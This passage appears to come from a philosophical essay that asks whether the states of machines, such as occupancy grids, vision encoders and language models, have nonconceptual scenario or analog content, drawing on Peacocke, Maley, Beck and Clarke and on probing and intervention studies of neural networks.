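Peacocke defined scenario content for conscious perception. Applying it to machines extends his idea, but some machines have states that come close to meeting his definition. For example, many driving systems build an occupancy grid, a three-dimensional map that divides the space around the car into cells and marks which ones are occupied.

A space 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 3 metres high, with the car in the middle, can be divided into 20 × 20 × 6 = 2,400 half-metre cells. If each cell is either occupied or empty, there are 2²⁴⁰⁰ ways of filling the space. Suppose the system has determined whether 600 of the cells are occupied, and the other 1,800 are behind obstacles or out of view. Then 2¹⁸⁰⁰ fillings are consistent with what it has determined, and the content of its state is the set of these fillings. Determining one more cell would halve their number, so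 a state that represents more allows fewer fillings.

The state is correct if the actual arrangement of things is in the set. A single bollard in a cell marked empty makes the state incorrect, even if the other 599 marks are right. Engineers would usually want to know what proportion of the marks are right, but that measures the state's accuracy, whereas Peacocke's definition gives the condition for correctness.

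The grid matches the definition in several ways. Its origin and axes move with the car, its marks apply to a particular time, and it does not specify what is in areas the sensors could not reach. A cell counts as occupied whether it contains a hedge or a pedestrian, so the system can be in this state without classifying anything as a hedge or a pedestrian.

The grid falls short most obviously in detail. A person can tell apart points much closer together than the width of a cell, and the grid records no orientation or colour. Engineers could fix both problems, but the grid would have to store more data. At a cell width of 5 centimetres, the same space would contain 2.4 million cells.

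A more interesting shortfall is that the grid can't pick out every set of fillings. Suppose the system has evidence that there is a post in at least one of two neighbouring cells but can't tell which. Of the four ways to fill the two cells, the evidence rules out only the one that leaves both empty. A scenario can include just the other three, but a grid that marks each cell occupied, empty or open can only allow one, two or all four.

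Many real grids also store a probability for each cell instead of a definite mark. An engineer can count a cell as settled once its probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1, but a different threshold would produce a different set of fillings and so a different content. Peacocke's definition sorts fillings into those that fit and those that don't, so it doesn't obviously cover a state that only makes some fillings more likely than others.

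The axes also differ, since the woman's capture how things look to her, while engineers chose where to put the car's. This difference matters less if the car steers by the grid, because the forward axis is then the direction in which the car will go, and an error along it can cause a collision.

### The square and the diamond

Even a grid fine enough to match human vision would miss some differences between experiences. We can see a square turned by 45 degrees as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. These two experiences differ, but their scenario content is the same because the figure fills the same points in the same colours.

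Peacocke therefore added a second layer, protopropositional content, which contains objects, properties and relations. Someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, while someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about the lines that bisect its angles. Neither perception requires the concept of symmetry or of an angle. At this layer, a thing can also look curved or parallel to something else.

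Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, gives a similar example from music. Middle C and the F sharp above it, played together on a piano, can sound like an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth. A listener can hear the difference without knowing any music theory. Peacocke concludes that a description of experience has to mention the ways we perceive properties as well as the properties themselves. He uses these ways to explain concepts, but does not take them to be concepts themselves. Someone has the concept *square* rather than *regular diamond* partly because she is ready to judge a thing square when she perceives its shape in one of these ways and not the other.

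Michael Tye thinks we can explain the difference between the two experiences without ways. On his Russellian account, both experiences represent the figure as square, but they differ in which further properties they represent. One suggestion is that the figure looks tilted when we see it as a square and upright when we see it as a diamond. If beliefs also have Russellian contents, they have the same kind of content as experiences. So Tye's account, like Peacocke's, needs a different theory of belief to yield two kinds of content.

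This case is hard to reproduce in a vision encoder. People can switch between the two ways of seeing while looking at the same drawing, but an encoder with fixed weights normally produces the same activations for the same image. Researchers could instead change the surroundings, for example by drawing a tilted frame around the figure, and check whether the activations for the patches inside the frame come to resemble those for an ordinary square. But Peacocke could attribute such a change to symmetry and Tye to tilt, and probes for both might well succeed. To decide between them, researchers would have to alter the information about one of these properties while leaving the information about the other intact.

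### Reading depth and surfaces from frozen encoders

The activations of a vision encoder, unlike the cells of an occupancy grid, have no meaning assigned by engineers, so researchers use probes to find out what spatial information they carry. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, compared a range of encoders with their weights fixed. The researchers trained a small network on the activations to predict how far away the surface at each pixel was, or which way it faced. They made this probe nonlinear and drew on several layers because they saw no reason to expect an encoder to store depth linearly or in one place.

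The table gives the percentage of pixels the probes predicted correctly. A predicted depth counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so for a surface 4 metres away, anything between 3.2 and 5 metres counts. A predicted orientation must be within 11.25 degrees of the true one. For single objects, the probe predicted only relative depth, on a scale from the nearest visible point to the farthest.

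| Encoder | Training | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Orientation, rooms | Orientation, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 93 | 69 | 62 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 83 | 52 | 58 | 40 |
| MiDaS | Estimating depth | 79 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| MAE | Images alone | 68 | 36 | 45 | 30 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 52 | 25 | 29 | 17 |

CLIP's score for rooms probably overstates how well it represents depth. El Banani and colleagues think its activations support little more than rough rules, such as "pixels showing the floor are close". A rule like this works fairly well in rooms but not for objects photographed from many angles. Captions do not fully explain the low scores, because a version of CLIP with a different architecture reached 78 per cent for depth in rooms.

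The researchers also tested whether encoders treat a point in the same way when it appears in photographs from different viewpoints. Without training a probe, they matched each patch in one photograph to the patch in the other with the most similar activations. DINOv2's matches were right 91 per cent of the time for views of an object less than 30 degrees apart, but only 32 per cent of the time for views 90 to 120 degrees apart. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 91 to 11 per cent. When it made errors on chairs, it tended to match a leg with a different leg, often one in a similar position in the picture. It seemed to combine information about a part's kind and its location in the image, neither of which is a position in three-dimensional space.

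El Banani and colleagues treated depth and consistency across views as two signs of a single ability, which they called 3D awareness. A later paper, *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), reports however that DINOv2 and V-JEPA, an encoder trained on video, match points across views very well but do much worse when a probe has to recover the overall 3D structure of a scene. An encoder can therefore recognise the same point across views well without carrying much readable information about where it is. Among video generators, by contrast, those with better consistency also tended to do better on the 3D probes.

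*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) uses a stricter test of orientation than El Banani and colleagues, whose probe described each surface relative to the camera that took the picture. The newer probe receives features from several views and has to describe all the surfaces in one shared frame of reference. According to the paper, the probe only reads out geometry already in the features. But the probe combines the views with an attention mechanism, so it might do some of the alignment itself. Comparing different encoders with the same probe would help separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's.

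*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examines the viewer's position, testing eight frozen models on photographs of pairs of objects. The researchers trained linear probes to read the camera's direction from the activations, using a limited range of camera positions, and then tested them outside that range. The probes still worked for seven of the eight models, while decoders that relied on the visible geometry of the image failed on the same positions. This is better evidence than high accuracy on familiar viewpoints, which a probe could achieve by learning which flat patterns go with which directions.

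### Positioned content, or material for it?

None of these studies set out to test Peacocke's theory. To apply it to their results, we can turn a depth map into a partial scenario. Along each line of sight, the space is empty up to the predicted depth, there is a surface at that depth, and whatever lies beyond is unspecified. This requires information about the camera, such as its focal length. Suppose a pixel is 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, its predicted depth is 3 metres, and the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels. The surface is then 100 × 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6 metres to the right. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it would be 0.3 metres. If the encoder carries no information about the focal length, the researchers supply part of the scenario.

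The metres also come from the training data, since the depth probe for rooms learned from about 24,000 images with measured distances. A large object far away can produce the same image as a small one nearby, but a scenario can allow for this ambiguity because it is a set of ways of filling space. If an encoder's state is compatible with both a toy car close to the camera and a real one farther off, its content can include both fillings. The state would then represent shape and relative depth but not size.

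A more serious doubt is whether the probe, rather than the encoder, computes depth. A network can also estimate depth from the pixels of a digital photograph, and nobody thinks the photograph has scenario content for that reason. Comparing encoders partly answers this doubt. El Banani and colleagues used the same type of probe for every encoder, so the gap between DINOv2 and CLIP must come from their activations, and depth information is much easier to extract from DINOv2's. But this doesn't settle whether the activations have the function of representing depth.

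MiDaS was trained with a reward for correct depth, so of the models in the table, it has the best claim to having states whose function is to represent depth. DINOv2's training rewarded similar activations for different parts of the same image, among other things, and never rewarded depth as such. Yet the probe recovered depth better from DINOv2. DINOv2's developers had used the collection of room photographs to help select its training images, which may have helped it there, but it also did better on objects. So the encoder that yields the most information about depth is not the one with the clearest function of representing it. Training may have favoured information about depth in DINOv2 indirectly, because that information helped with the task that was rewarded, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show this.

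Another result bears on whether there is a single spatial content. In a scenario, the way depth changes across a surface determines which way the surface faces. If the depth and orientation probes were both decoding a single layout, we might therefore expect them to make errors in the same places. For DINOv2 on indoor scenes, the correlation between their errors was only 0.13 across pixels and 0.37 across images. This is only weak evidence against a single layout, because a probe that put a whole wall half a metre too far away could still get its orientation right. El Banani and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the different visual cues that the two tasks rely on.

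Consistency across views is also an ambiguous sign of scenario content. Suppose a mug's handle is straight ahead of one camera and to the left of another. A scenario's axes are defined relative to the viewer, so the handle is in a different place in each camera's scenario. States with scenario content should therefore differ between the two views in a way that corresponds to the change of position. An encoder that produces the same activations for the handle in both photographs might only be registering that it is a handle. The linear probes for camera direction are more relevant, because they suggest that activations vary systematically with viewpoint. But they recover only one relation between the camera and two objects, and a scenario needs a value for every point. Similarly, *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) probes for single continuous measurements of a whole image, and many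 different fillings would give the same value for any one of these.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that some encoders carry spatial information in an accessible form, but only weak evidence that this information is positioned content. The evidence would be stronger if a later part of the system used the information as positioned content. Suppose a robot uses its encoder to reach for objects, and researchers shift the activations so that the probe's estimate of a cup's position moves 10 centimetres to the left. If the robot's hand then goes 10 centimetres too far to the left, the activations are guiding its action as a representation of where the cup is.

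### Spatial content without concepts

Peacocke once rejected the autonomy thesis, which says that something can have states with nonconceptual content even if it has no concepts. This gave him a reason to deny that an isolated encoder could have scenario content.

Peacocke's argument starts from the idea that a creature has states with genuinely spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way. To do this, it must use those states to build and update an integrated representation of its environment, so that it can identify a place as one it has been to before. This requires it to represent both the layout of the environment and its own changing position there. In 1992 he thought that representing one's own position requires at least a rudimentary concept of the first person. A creature without any concepts would therefore have no states with spatial content.

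José Luis Bermúdez challenged the last step. He agreed that a creature's grasp of its surroundings and its grasp of its own position depend on each other, but he argued in 1994 and later that both can be nonconceptual. An animal that returns to its burrow by a new route has to take account of where it is now, but that doesn't mean it can think about itself with the concept *I*, for example by wondering whether it existed before it could remember anything. Peacocke wasn't persuaded at first, but in 2002 he accepted the autonomy thesis for much the same reason.

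The occupancy grid shows how a system could keep track of its own position without a concept of itself. When the car moves 2 metres forward, the system shifts every mark four cells back. A mark's place in the grid is its place relative to the car, so no cell or symbol stands for the car. This seems to meet part of Peacocke's requirement, although recognising a place on a second visit would also require a stored map.

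Peacocke gave up the claim that keeping track of one's position requires a first-person concept, but he kept the claim that spatial content requires the ability to keep track. A vision encoder that processes one photograph at a time keeps no record of where the last one was taken, and it never has to recognise a place. On Peacocke's later view it still lacks genuinely spatial content, because it has no map of its surroundings. Its lack of a body may matter less, since his more recent work allows that a subject with nonconceptual content about its own position need not be embodied. A system that combined the encoder's output over time would be a better candidate, provided that it identified places and not just similar views. Chrisley's navigation network shows how easily a system can group similar views without identifying places, since it sometimes gave similar codes to different cells that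 produced the same sensation.

*Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, which Bermúdez co-wrote, gives another argument for the autonomy thesis. It holds that having a concept requires sensitivity to reasons, which comes only with language. If we need to explain the behaviour of creatures without language by what they represent, then those creatures must have states with nonconceptual content even though they have no concepts. An encoder on its own would also lack concepts under the first premise, because it has no language. But the argument also needs behaviour to explain, and an isolated encoder only produces vectors. The argument is stronger for a robot that avoids obstacles.

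Even if such a robot had spatial content, Peacocke would distinguish this from thinking of the world as objective. In the 2001 paper he considers a creature that can tell whether three things are in a straight line, but only by looking at them or consulting its mental map. A child who lays a straight edge along the three things also understands that they can be in line whether or not she can see it, and that there are other ways to find out. Peacocke thinks that having the concept of being in a straight line requires being open to such further evidence, with no fixed limit on what it might be. He concludes that content can be objective without the creature conceiving of it as objective. By this standard, a driving system that relies only on its sensors and map could correctly represent three traffic cones as being in line and still lack the concept.

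### Pictures instead of sentences

If some network states have content of this kind, we need a way to specify it. We specify the content of a belief with a "that"-clause, as in "she believes that the kettle is red". Ron Chrisley's *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) argues that this will not work for nonconceptual content, and that theorists should draw on what they learn from designing robots that act in real space and time.

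In later work, Chrisley and Joel Parthemore made a more specific proposal for visual experience. They argue that a sentence normally specifies a content by expressing it, and that no sentence can adequately express what is nonconceptual in an experience. They suggest using depictions instead, which can either evoke the experience in the viewer or refer to it. Making and combining depictions by hand would be impractical, so they propose generating them from the states of a robot or simulated agent that perceives and acts. The agent doesn't need to have experiences itself. It serves as a model of an organism, and the depictions specify what that organism would experience.

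Chrisley and Parthemore were studying experience, but we could use a similar method for network states that nobody takes to be conscious. The depth maps that El Banani and colleagues produced from their probes are depictions of roughly this sort. They show at a glance that DINOv2's activations support a detailed picture of a cow's ear, while CLIP's support only a blur.

But pictures can't easily show what a state leaves open. A picture of the occupancy grid has to show something for the 1,800 open cells. If it shows them in grey, someone has to explain in words that grey means "not settled" rather than fog. Peacocke's own method avoids this problem because his sentences refer to a content without expressing it. "The set of fillings that agree with these 600 marks" picks out the grid's content exactly, in terms the driving system needn't understand. Pictures are more useful for an encoder,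 whose activations come with no list of marks to refer to. But a picture made from those activations also depends on the probe that produced it, so a blur may come from the probe rather than the activations.

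## The content view, second form: analog content in activation spaces

Scenario content suits states that represent a whole layout, but many states represent just one magnitude, such as a length, a duration or a number. For these, some defenders of the content view propose that perception represents the world in analog form, as a mercury thermometer does, whereas beliefs represent it in digital form, as a thermometer with a numerical display does. Activations are numbers that can vary by small amounts, so it is natural to extend the proposal to neural networks. Whether it applies depends on what "analog" means, and philosophers define the word in several ways.

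### What makes a representation analog

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Fred Dretske's 1981 definition of digital and analog form. A signal carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries no information about that thing beyond what being F entails. If it always carries more, it carries the information in analog form. In the hue network, the activation 0.028 carries the information that the patch is red, and it does so in analog form because it also carries the exact hue. The output word "red" carries the same information in digital form.

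On this definition, a signal is analog or digital only relative to a particular fact. The activation 0.028 carries in digital form the information that the hue is 10 degrees, since it carries nothing more specific about the patch. Sentences can also be analog relative to the simpler facts they imply. "The giraffe is drinking from a river" carries the information that the giraffe is drinking, and also specifies what it is drinking from. An embedding of a photograph of the giraffe carries the same information along with many more details. Most embeddings therefore count as analog on Dretske's definition, but so do many things that people say and believe.

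In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley defines a representation as analog if it has some magnitude *P* that specifies the represented magnitude *Q* and varies monotonically with it. This means that as *Q* rises, *P* must never fall (or, in a scheme that runs the other way, never rise). *P* can have a limited resolution. For example, if the liquid in a thermometer moves only in whole centimetres, with one centimetre for each degree from 0 to 100, a rise from 20.2 to 20.4 degrees might leave the height unchanged, but any rise in the height reflects a rise in temperature. A numerical display is different because the digits "34" need not be bigger or taller than the digits "33", as Maley notes in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*.

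Maley's definition allows steps, which matters for networks because computers store activations with limited precision. An older definition, from Nelson Goodman, requires that there always be a third value between any two. *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (Beck 2023) calls this the classic version of the continuous conception. No activation in a digital computer meets Goodman's definition, but many could meet Maley's.

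The hue unit meets Maley's definition if we measure hue in degrees from 0 to 360, since its activation rises steadily with the angle. But hue is circular, so hues of 359 and 1 degrees look almost the same, while the unit's activations for them, 0.997 and 0.003, are at opposite ends of its range. A network that encodes hue as the sine and cosine of its angle gives these two hues similar activations. Neither number rises steadily around the whole circle, so we have to consider both together to count this code as analog. Maley extends his definition to several dimensions to cover maps and photographs, and the extension seems to cover this code too.

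However, we can't choose the relevant relations freely. Maley imagines a scheme that maps 0 degrees to a height of 12 centimetres, 1 degree to 44 and 2 degrees to 5. Even this scheme preserves order if we may invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible probe could recover numbers from activations that have no sensible arrangement, but its success would not make the activations analog. For a network, the relations that count should be ones its later layers respond to, such as how far an activation lies along some direction.

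### Pictures and patches

Some analog representations are also iconic, or picture-like. According to pictorialism, as Clarke (2021) calls it in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, each meaningful part of an icon depicts a part of the scene and several of that part's properties together. For example, in a photograph of an origami cat, the region that shows the tail also shows its shape, colour and orientation.

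Clarke argues that early vision isn't iconic in this sense. When one item differs from the rest in a single feature, such as colour, people find it about as quickly among thirty items as among three. If early vision recorded colour and orientation together, people should be just as quick to find a single grey horizontal line among grey vertical and black horizontal ones. But this search gets slower as the display grows. People who see a blue T, a green X and a red O for a fifth of a second also regularly report combinations that weren't there, such as a blue O. Clarke concludes that early vision is iconic in the way a map is, and calls such representations analogue maps. A map can show that there is red at some location without showing the shape of the red thing.

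Quilty-Dunn's *Visual Icons* describes icons as structures that coordinate several analog dimensions. Visual icons have mandatory dimensions, whose values can't repeat, and optional ones, whose values can. Location is a natural example of a mandatory dimension and colour of an optional one, since every point in a photograph has its own location, while the same red can appear at many points or at none.

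Neither author discusses vision encoders, but their accounts suggest different conclusions about different parts of one. The patch embeddings have something like the required structure, since each location in the grid has its own vector and similar colours or textures can recur across vectors. Attention weakens the resemblance. The vector for the patch with the cat's tail soon carries information about the rest of the photograph, so it no longer represents only the tail. A single embedding that averages all the patches has no parts that correspond to regions of the scene. It might be analog without being iconic, since an analog representation need not have parts that are themselves representations.

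### From a continuous vector to analog content

Activation vectors vary continuously, but this doesn't establish that their content is analog, because the variation may not represent any magnitude. Suppose a spam filter scores emails on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and gives one email 0.91 and another 0.97. Each score may represent only that the email is spam, with the difference reflecting the strength of the evidence rather than the amount of spam in each email.

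If an activation has the function of tracking a magnitude and varies with it in an orderly way, the vehicle is analog in Maley's sense, but the content is not necessarily analog. The content might still be that the patch has a hue of 10 degrees, which a person could believe. Philippe Chuard warns against inferring nonconceptual content from analog representation for this kind of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, he suggests that the analog–digital distinction might separate two types of conceptual content, or might apply only to vehicles.

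Beck offers a way to fill in the missing step. He distinguishes analog vehicles from analog contents and argues that, in human perception, the vehicles help explain the contents. Following Heck, he holds that theorists should choose contents whose structure matches the abilities they want to describe. Rational numbers suit temperatures because there is always another temperature between any two, while whole numbers are enough for counting the players on a basketball team. Similarly, if a thinker can freely recombine the parts of her thoughts, sentence-like contents describe her abilities well. For perceived magnitudes, Beck thinks the relevant ability is recognition.

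The idea comes from Peacocke, who held that a perception of three strokes has digital content because we can recognise three strokes at a glance, while a perception of 29 strokes has analog content because we can't tell 29 from 28 without counting. Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees. People might identify one number of strokes 85 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent of the time, so any cut-off between "recognisable" and "unrecognisable" would be arbitrary.

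He looks instead at how recognition changes from one value to the next. If it changes gradually, as it does for numbers above three, the content is analog. If it stays the same, as it does for one, two and three items, or changes suddenly, the content is digital. Colour categories show a sudden change. People discriminate two points on a rainbow better when one looks red and the other orange than when both look red, even if the physical difference is the same.

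Beck suggests modelling analog content as a set of scenarios that widens as the magnitude grows. A perception of seven strokes might be correct if there are between five and nine, and a perception of 27 if there are between 20 and 34.

On this account, an activation's geometry isn't enough to show that its content is analog. Researchers also need to know how well the system tells different values apart. The hue network's hidden unit is an analog vehicle, but the network outputs different words for hues of 55 and 65 degrees and the same word for 10 and 25. Its ability to tell hues apart changes suddenly at the boundaries between words. So if we extend the test to this network and go by its answers, its content is digital in Beck's sense.

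### Weber's law in numbers

The gradual pattern in human perception often follows Weber's law, under which our ability to discriminate two magnitudes depends on their ratio. In an example from Beck, it is no harder to tell a 4-inch line from a 5-inch line than a 40-inch line from a 50-inch line.

One way to get this result is to represent each magnitude on a logarithmic scale with a constant amount of noise. The distance between two numbers is then the logarithm of their ratio. The natural logarithm is 0.223 for both 10/8 and 100/80, but about 0.025 for 82/80. Suppose each number produces an internal value scattered around its logarithm with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the system picks the number with the higher internal value. The last column of the table shows how often it would be right.

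| Numbers | Difference | Distance on the logarithmic scale | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 0.223 | 85% |
| 80 and 100 | 20 | 0.223 | 85% |
| 80 and 82 | 2 | 0.025 | 55% |
| 50 and 51 | 1 | 0.020 | 54% |

A linear scale would give nearly the same percentages if the noise grew in proportion to the number, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for 8 and 12 for 80. So, as Beck acknowledges, we can't tell from behaviour that follows Weber's law whether the underlying scale is logarithmic.

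Beck does think Weber's law is good evidence for an analog vehicle. If a firing rate represents length, noise that slightly changes the rate will make the system confuse 40 inches with 39 or 41. He contrasts this with a brain that stores lengths in binary, where 40 is 101000, 39 is 100111 and 32 is 100000. Random noise would have to flip only one digit to turn 40 into 32, but four to turn it into 39. So a digital code gives no reason to expect confusion between neighbouring values. Someone could design digital noise that happens to produce Weber's law, but Beck considers this ad hoc.

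Beck's argument is weaker for artificial networks. Training could give a network ratio-dependent errors because small numbers are more common in its data, however it represents numbers. Researchers can compensate for this by examining the activations directly, whereas Beck had to argue without such direct evidence.

### Does analog content recombine?

Analog content supports the content view only if it differs from the content of beliefs. Beck argued that it does in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2011, published as a paper in 2012). States with conceptual content must meet Evans's generality constraint, and according to Beck, some states that represent magnitudes don't recombine as the constraint requires. He concluded that nonconceptual content extends beyond perception into cognition, and that whether a state has it is largely an empirical question about the structure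 of the underlying neural representations.

*Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind* (Clarke 2023) illustrates the argument with an experiment on infants. Xu and Spelke showed six-month-olds displays of dots until they lost interest, and then changed the number. Infants who had got used to 8 dots looked longer at 16 but not at 12. They seem to need a ratio of about 1 to 2 to tell two numbers apart. So an infant could represent 8 as less than 16, and 12 as less than 24, but apparently not 12 as less than 16. If these states had conceptual parts, the infant should be able to recombine "12" and "16" to represent 12 as less than 16. Beck made the argument about pigeons, but it applies at any level of acuity. An older infant who needs a ratio of 2 to 3 could compare 8 with 12 and 10 with 15, but not 10 with 12.

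Gillett and Gray both replied in 2014, and Beck answered them the same year. In *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, Gray (2014) suggested that pigeons probably have no number concepts but could have "numerical-ish" ones. On his preferred account, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish. A pigeon that fails to treat 38 pecks as fewer than 40 is therefore not missing a thought it should be able to have, because its concepts don't rank 38ish below 40ish. Gray agrees that the constraint would fail if the concepts were more sharply centred, so that 37ish was less than 38ish.

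A drawback of his solution is that Gray's concepts would have to obey different rules from ours. If 38ish is not less than 40ish, 40ish is not less than 42ish, and so on up to 50ish, then the ordinary ordering of numbers implies that 38ish is not less than 50ish.

Clarke challenges an earlier step in the argument by denying that discrimination stops at any ratio. In the table above, a system that compares 50 with 51 is right 54 per cent of the time, which would be hard to tell from guessing in twenty trials but fairly easy after about 700. Clarke reports that adults discriminated ratios of 50 to 51 better than chance when Sanford and Halberda ran enough trials. A model with no cut-off predicted the responses of 398 of the 410 participants significantly better than a model on which people give up and guess. So an infant who can represent 12 and 16 at all can probably represent 12 as less than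 16, though unreliably.

Clarke also argues that these states have separable parts. Five-year-olds who can't yet count properly can watch two groups of blue dots disappear behind a block and then judge whether there are more blue dots in total than red dots on the screen. To do this, they have to combine two approximate numbers and compare the result with a third.

According to Clarke, Beck has acknowledged the problem with cut-offs, and his 2023 paper uses the same point against Peacocke. This seems to remove the main support for his original argument. But it doesn't show that the states are conceptual, because the generality constraint requires more than comparisons between numbers. A child might combine "about 12" with "about 16", and with groups of dots or tones, but be unable to combine either with most other things she can represent. The stronger case for nonconceptual content now depends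 on how isolated these states are from the rest of thought.

Researchers could run the same test on a network by training it to compare 8 dots with 16 and 12 with 24, then testing it on 12 versus 16. A network with fixed weights and no internal noise always gives the same answer to the same picture, so repeating a trial would add nothing. Researchers would need many different pictures of 12 and 16 dots to tell a weak ability from none.

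### Numbers and days in language models

Researchers can change a language model's activations as well as measure them, so they can test how the model represents magnitudes. Suppose it represents a number by an activation's position along a line. Moving the activation a short way along the line should make the model act as if the number were slightly larger, and moving it farther should have a larger effect. If the model instead stores the number as separate digits, changing one digit could turn 40 into 90 as easily as into 41.

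Studies of numbers have found signs of both. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced models' activations for different numbers to a few dimensions and found that larger numbers were spaced more closely together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. This resembles the scale in the Weber example, but the spacing alone doesn't show that a model's mistakes depend on ratios.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva reported a different pattern of mistakes. Models' wrong answers to numerical problems tended to be wrong in individual digits instead of clustering around the right value. A model might answer 547 when the right answer is 447. Their probes recovered each digit from its own circular arrangement, and interventions on the activations supported this account. The errors are much like those Beck expects from a digital code, although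 each digit's vehicle is a position on a circle.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers. It describes their activations for numbers as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On the line, 40 is next to 39 and far from 90, but on the circle that repeats every 10 steps, 40 and 90 fall at the same point because they end in the same digit. When the researchers replaced an activation with the fitted helix for another number, the answer moved towards the sum with that other number, so the models were using the helix to add. But the helix includes both the line and the circles, so this result doesn't show which of them carried the magnitude.

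In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues reported an early example of a circular representation. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, so adding two days to Friday means moving two-sevenths of the way round to Sunday. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models used the circle to answer such questions. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right. GPT-2 got only 8 right, about what guessing would give, even though it has the circle too. So a model can have an orderly arrangement of activations without being able to use it for the obvious task.

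This case also shows that an analog vehicle can carry content that is not plausibly nonconceptual. The position for Friday lies between those for Thursday and Saturday, as an analog account requires. Yet it seems to represent only that the day is Friday, which anyone with the concept of Friday can believe.

### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed study of a magnitude inside a language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to compute how long the line has become. Suppose a line has room for 60 characters and 54 have been used. The next word fits if it is "lamp", which takes five characters with the space before it, but not if it is "window", which takes seven.

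The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. It computes this count by adding the lengths of the tokens. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left on the line of text. The bends allow nearby counts to have similar activations without squeezing all the counts onto one short straight line, where neighbours would be hard to tell apart.

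Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and they liken these sequences to visual illusions. Both results suggest that the model relies on the curve. An analog reading also predicts how large the effect of an intervention should be. Moving the activation from the position for 40 characters to the position for 45 should make the model end the line about five characters early, and moving it to the position for 50 should double the effect. Erasing the count couldn't show that it is analog, because erasing a digital count would also disrupt the line breaks.

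*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, from 2026, tracks how a count like this develops in a small model trained only to predict line breaks in synthetic text. An ordered, one-dimensional arrangement of counts emerged fairly abruptly, at about the time the model began to break lines accurately. Removing the part of the activations that carried the count had no effect early in training, but had a growing effect as the arrangement formed. This is good evidence that the arrangement came to affect the model's output. But the intervention removed the count without shifting it, so the result doesn't show that the order of the positions matters.

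It isn't yet clear how common such curves are. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looks for them in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped into lines of 150 characters. Each token is labeled with the number of characters since the last line break, so that researchers can compare activations at different counts.

Whether the count has analog content, as opposed to an analog vehicle, depends on the model's errors. With the 15 per cent noise assumed in the Weber example, a count of 54 would typically be off by about eight characters, too much to choose between "lamp" and "window". A model that breaks lines accurately must therefore have a more precise count. If its accuracy declined gradually as lines got longer, its content would be analog by Beck's test. If it were equally accurate at 20 and at 120 characters, its content would be digital by the same test,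 even though the vehicle is a smooth curve. A study of line breaks at many widths could settle this without examining the model's activations.

### Magnitude and symbol together

The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also hard to classify because we can describe the same activations as a position on the curve or as a list of active sparse features, and the list looks more like a set of symbols. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as divided up by families of these features, each active for only a limited range of counts. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

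*Analog and Digital Representation Reconsidered*, a 2026 conference abstract, rejects the assumption that the two formats exclude each other and assigns them to parts of a network. An analog representation is a single node, or a small group of nodes, whose state tracks a value. A digital representation is a larger structure whose connections and decoding rules determine what different combinations of tokens mean. Hybrid systems also need interface nodes to convert one format into the other. In the hue network, the six scores for the output words serve as the interface, converting an exact hue into one of six answers.

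Beck's defence of a sharp distinction doesn't carry over easily to artificial networks. He accepts that "analog" could be made precise in several ways, some of which allow degrees. He prefers a two-way division because human perception happens to fall into clear groups, with perception that follows Weber's law in one and categorical perception in another. Artificial networks might not fall into the same groups, since engineers can build intermediate cases on purpose and training might produce them by accident.

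The content view is about particular states, so it allows for a mixed system, in which a model has states of both kinds. But in a mixed system it is harder to tell which state is responsible for a given answer. Researchers could test this with the helix. They could take a model processing the number 40 and shift only the straight-line part of its activation to the position for 60, leaving the circles alone. If the model then classified the number as greater than 50, the line would be guiding its comparisons as a magnitude. In a second test, they could shift only the circle of ten, from the position for 0 to the position for 7. If the model gave 7 as the last digit but still classified the number as less than 50, it would be using one vehicle for the number's size and another for its last digit.

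## The opposing view: activations as concepts

Scenario content and analog content are proposals about what a perception could represent but a belief could not. Conceptualists see no need for either, because they think perception, like belief, is conceptual. Their best-known argument starts from the fact that people look at things to find out what to believe.

### Seeing as a reason for believing

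Suppose a woman sees that a floor tile is square and so believes that it is. A knock on the head could cause the same belief, but it would give her no reason for it. McDowell wants to explain how experience can give reasons as well as cause beliefs. As Peacocke reports his argument, a rational thinker can step back and ask whether her experience supports her judgement. To do this, she has to consider the contents of both together, and McDowell thinks it is hard to see how she could unless both contents were conceptual.

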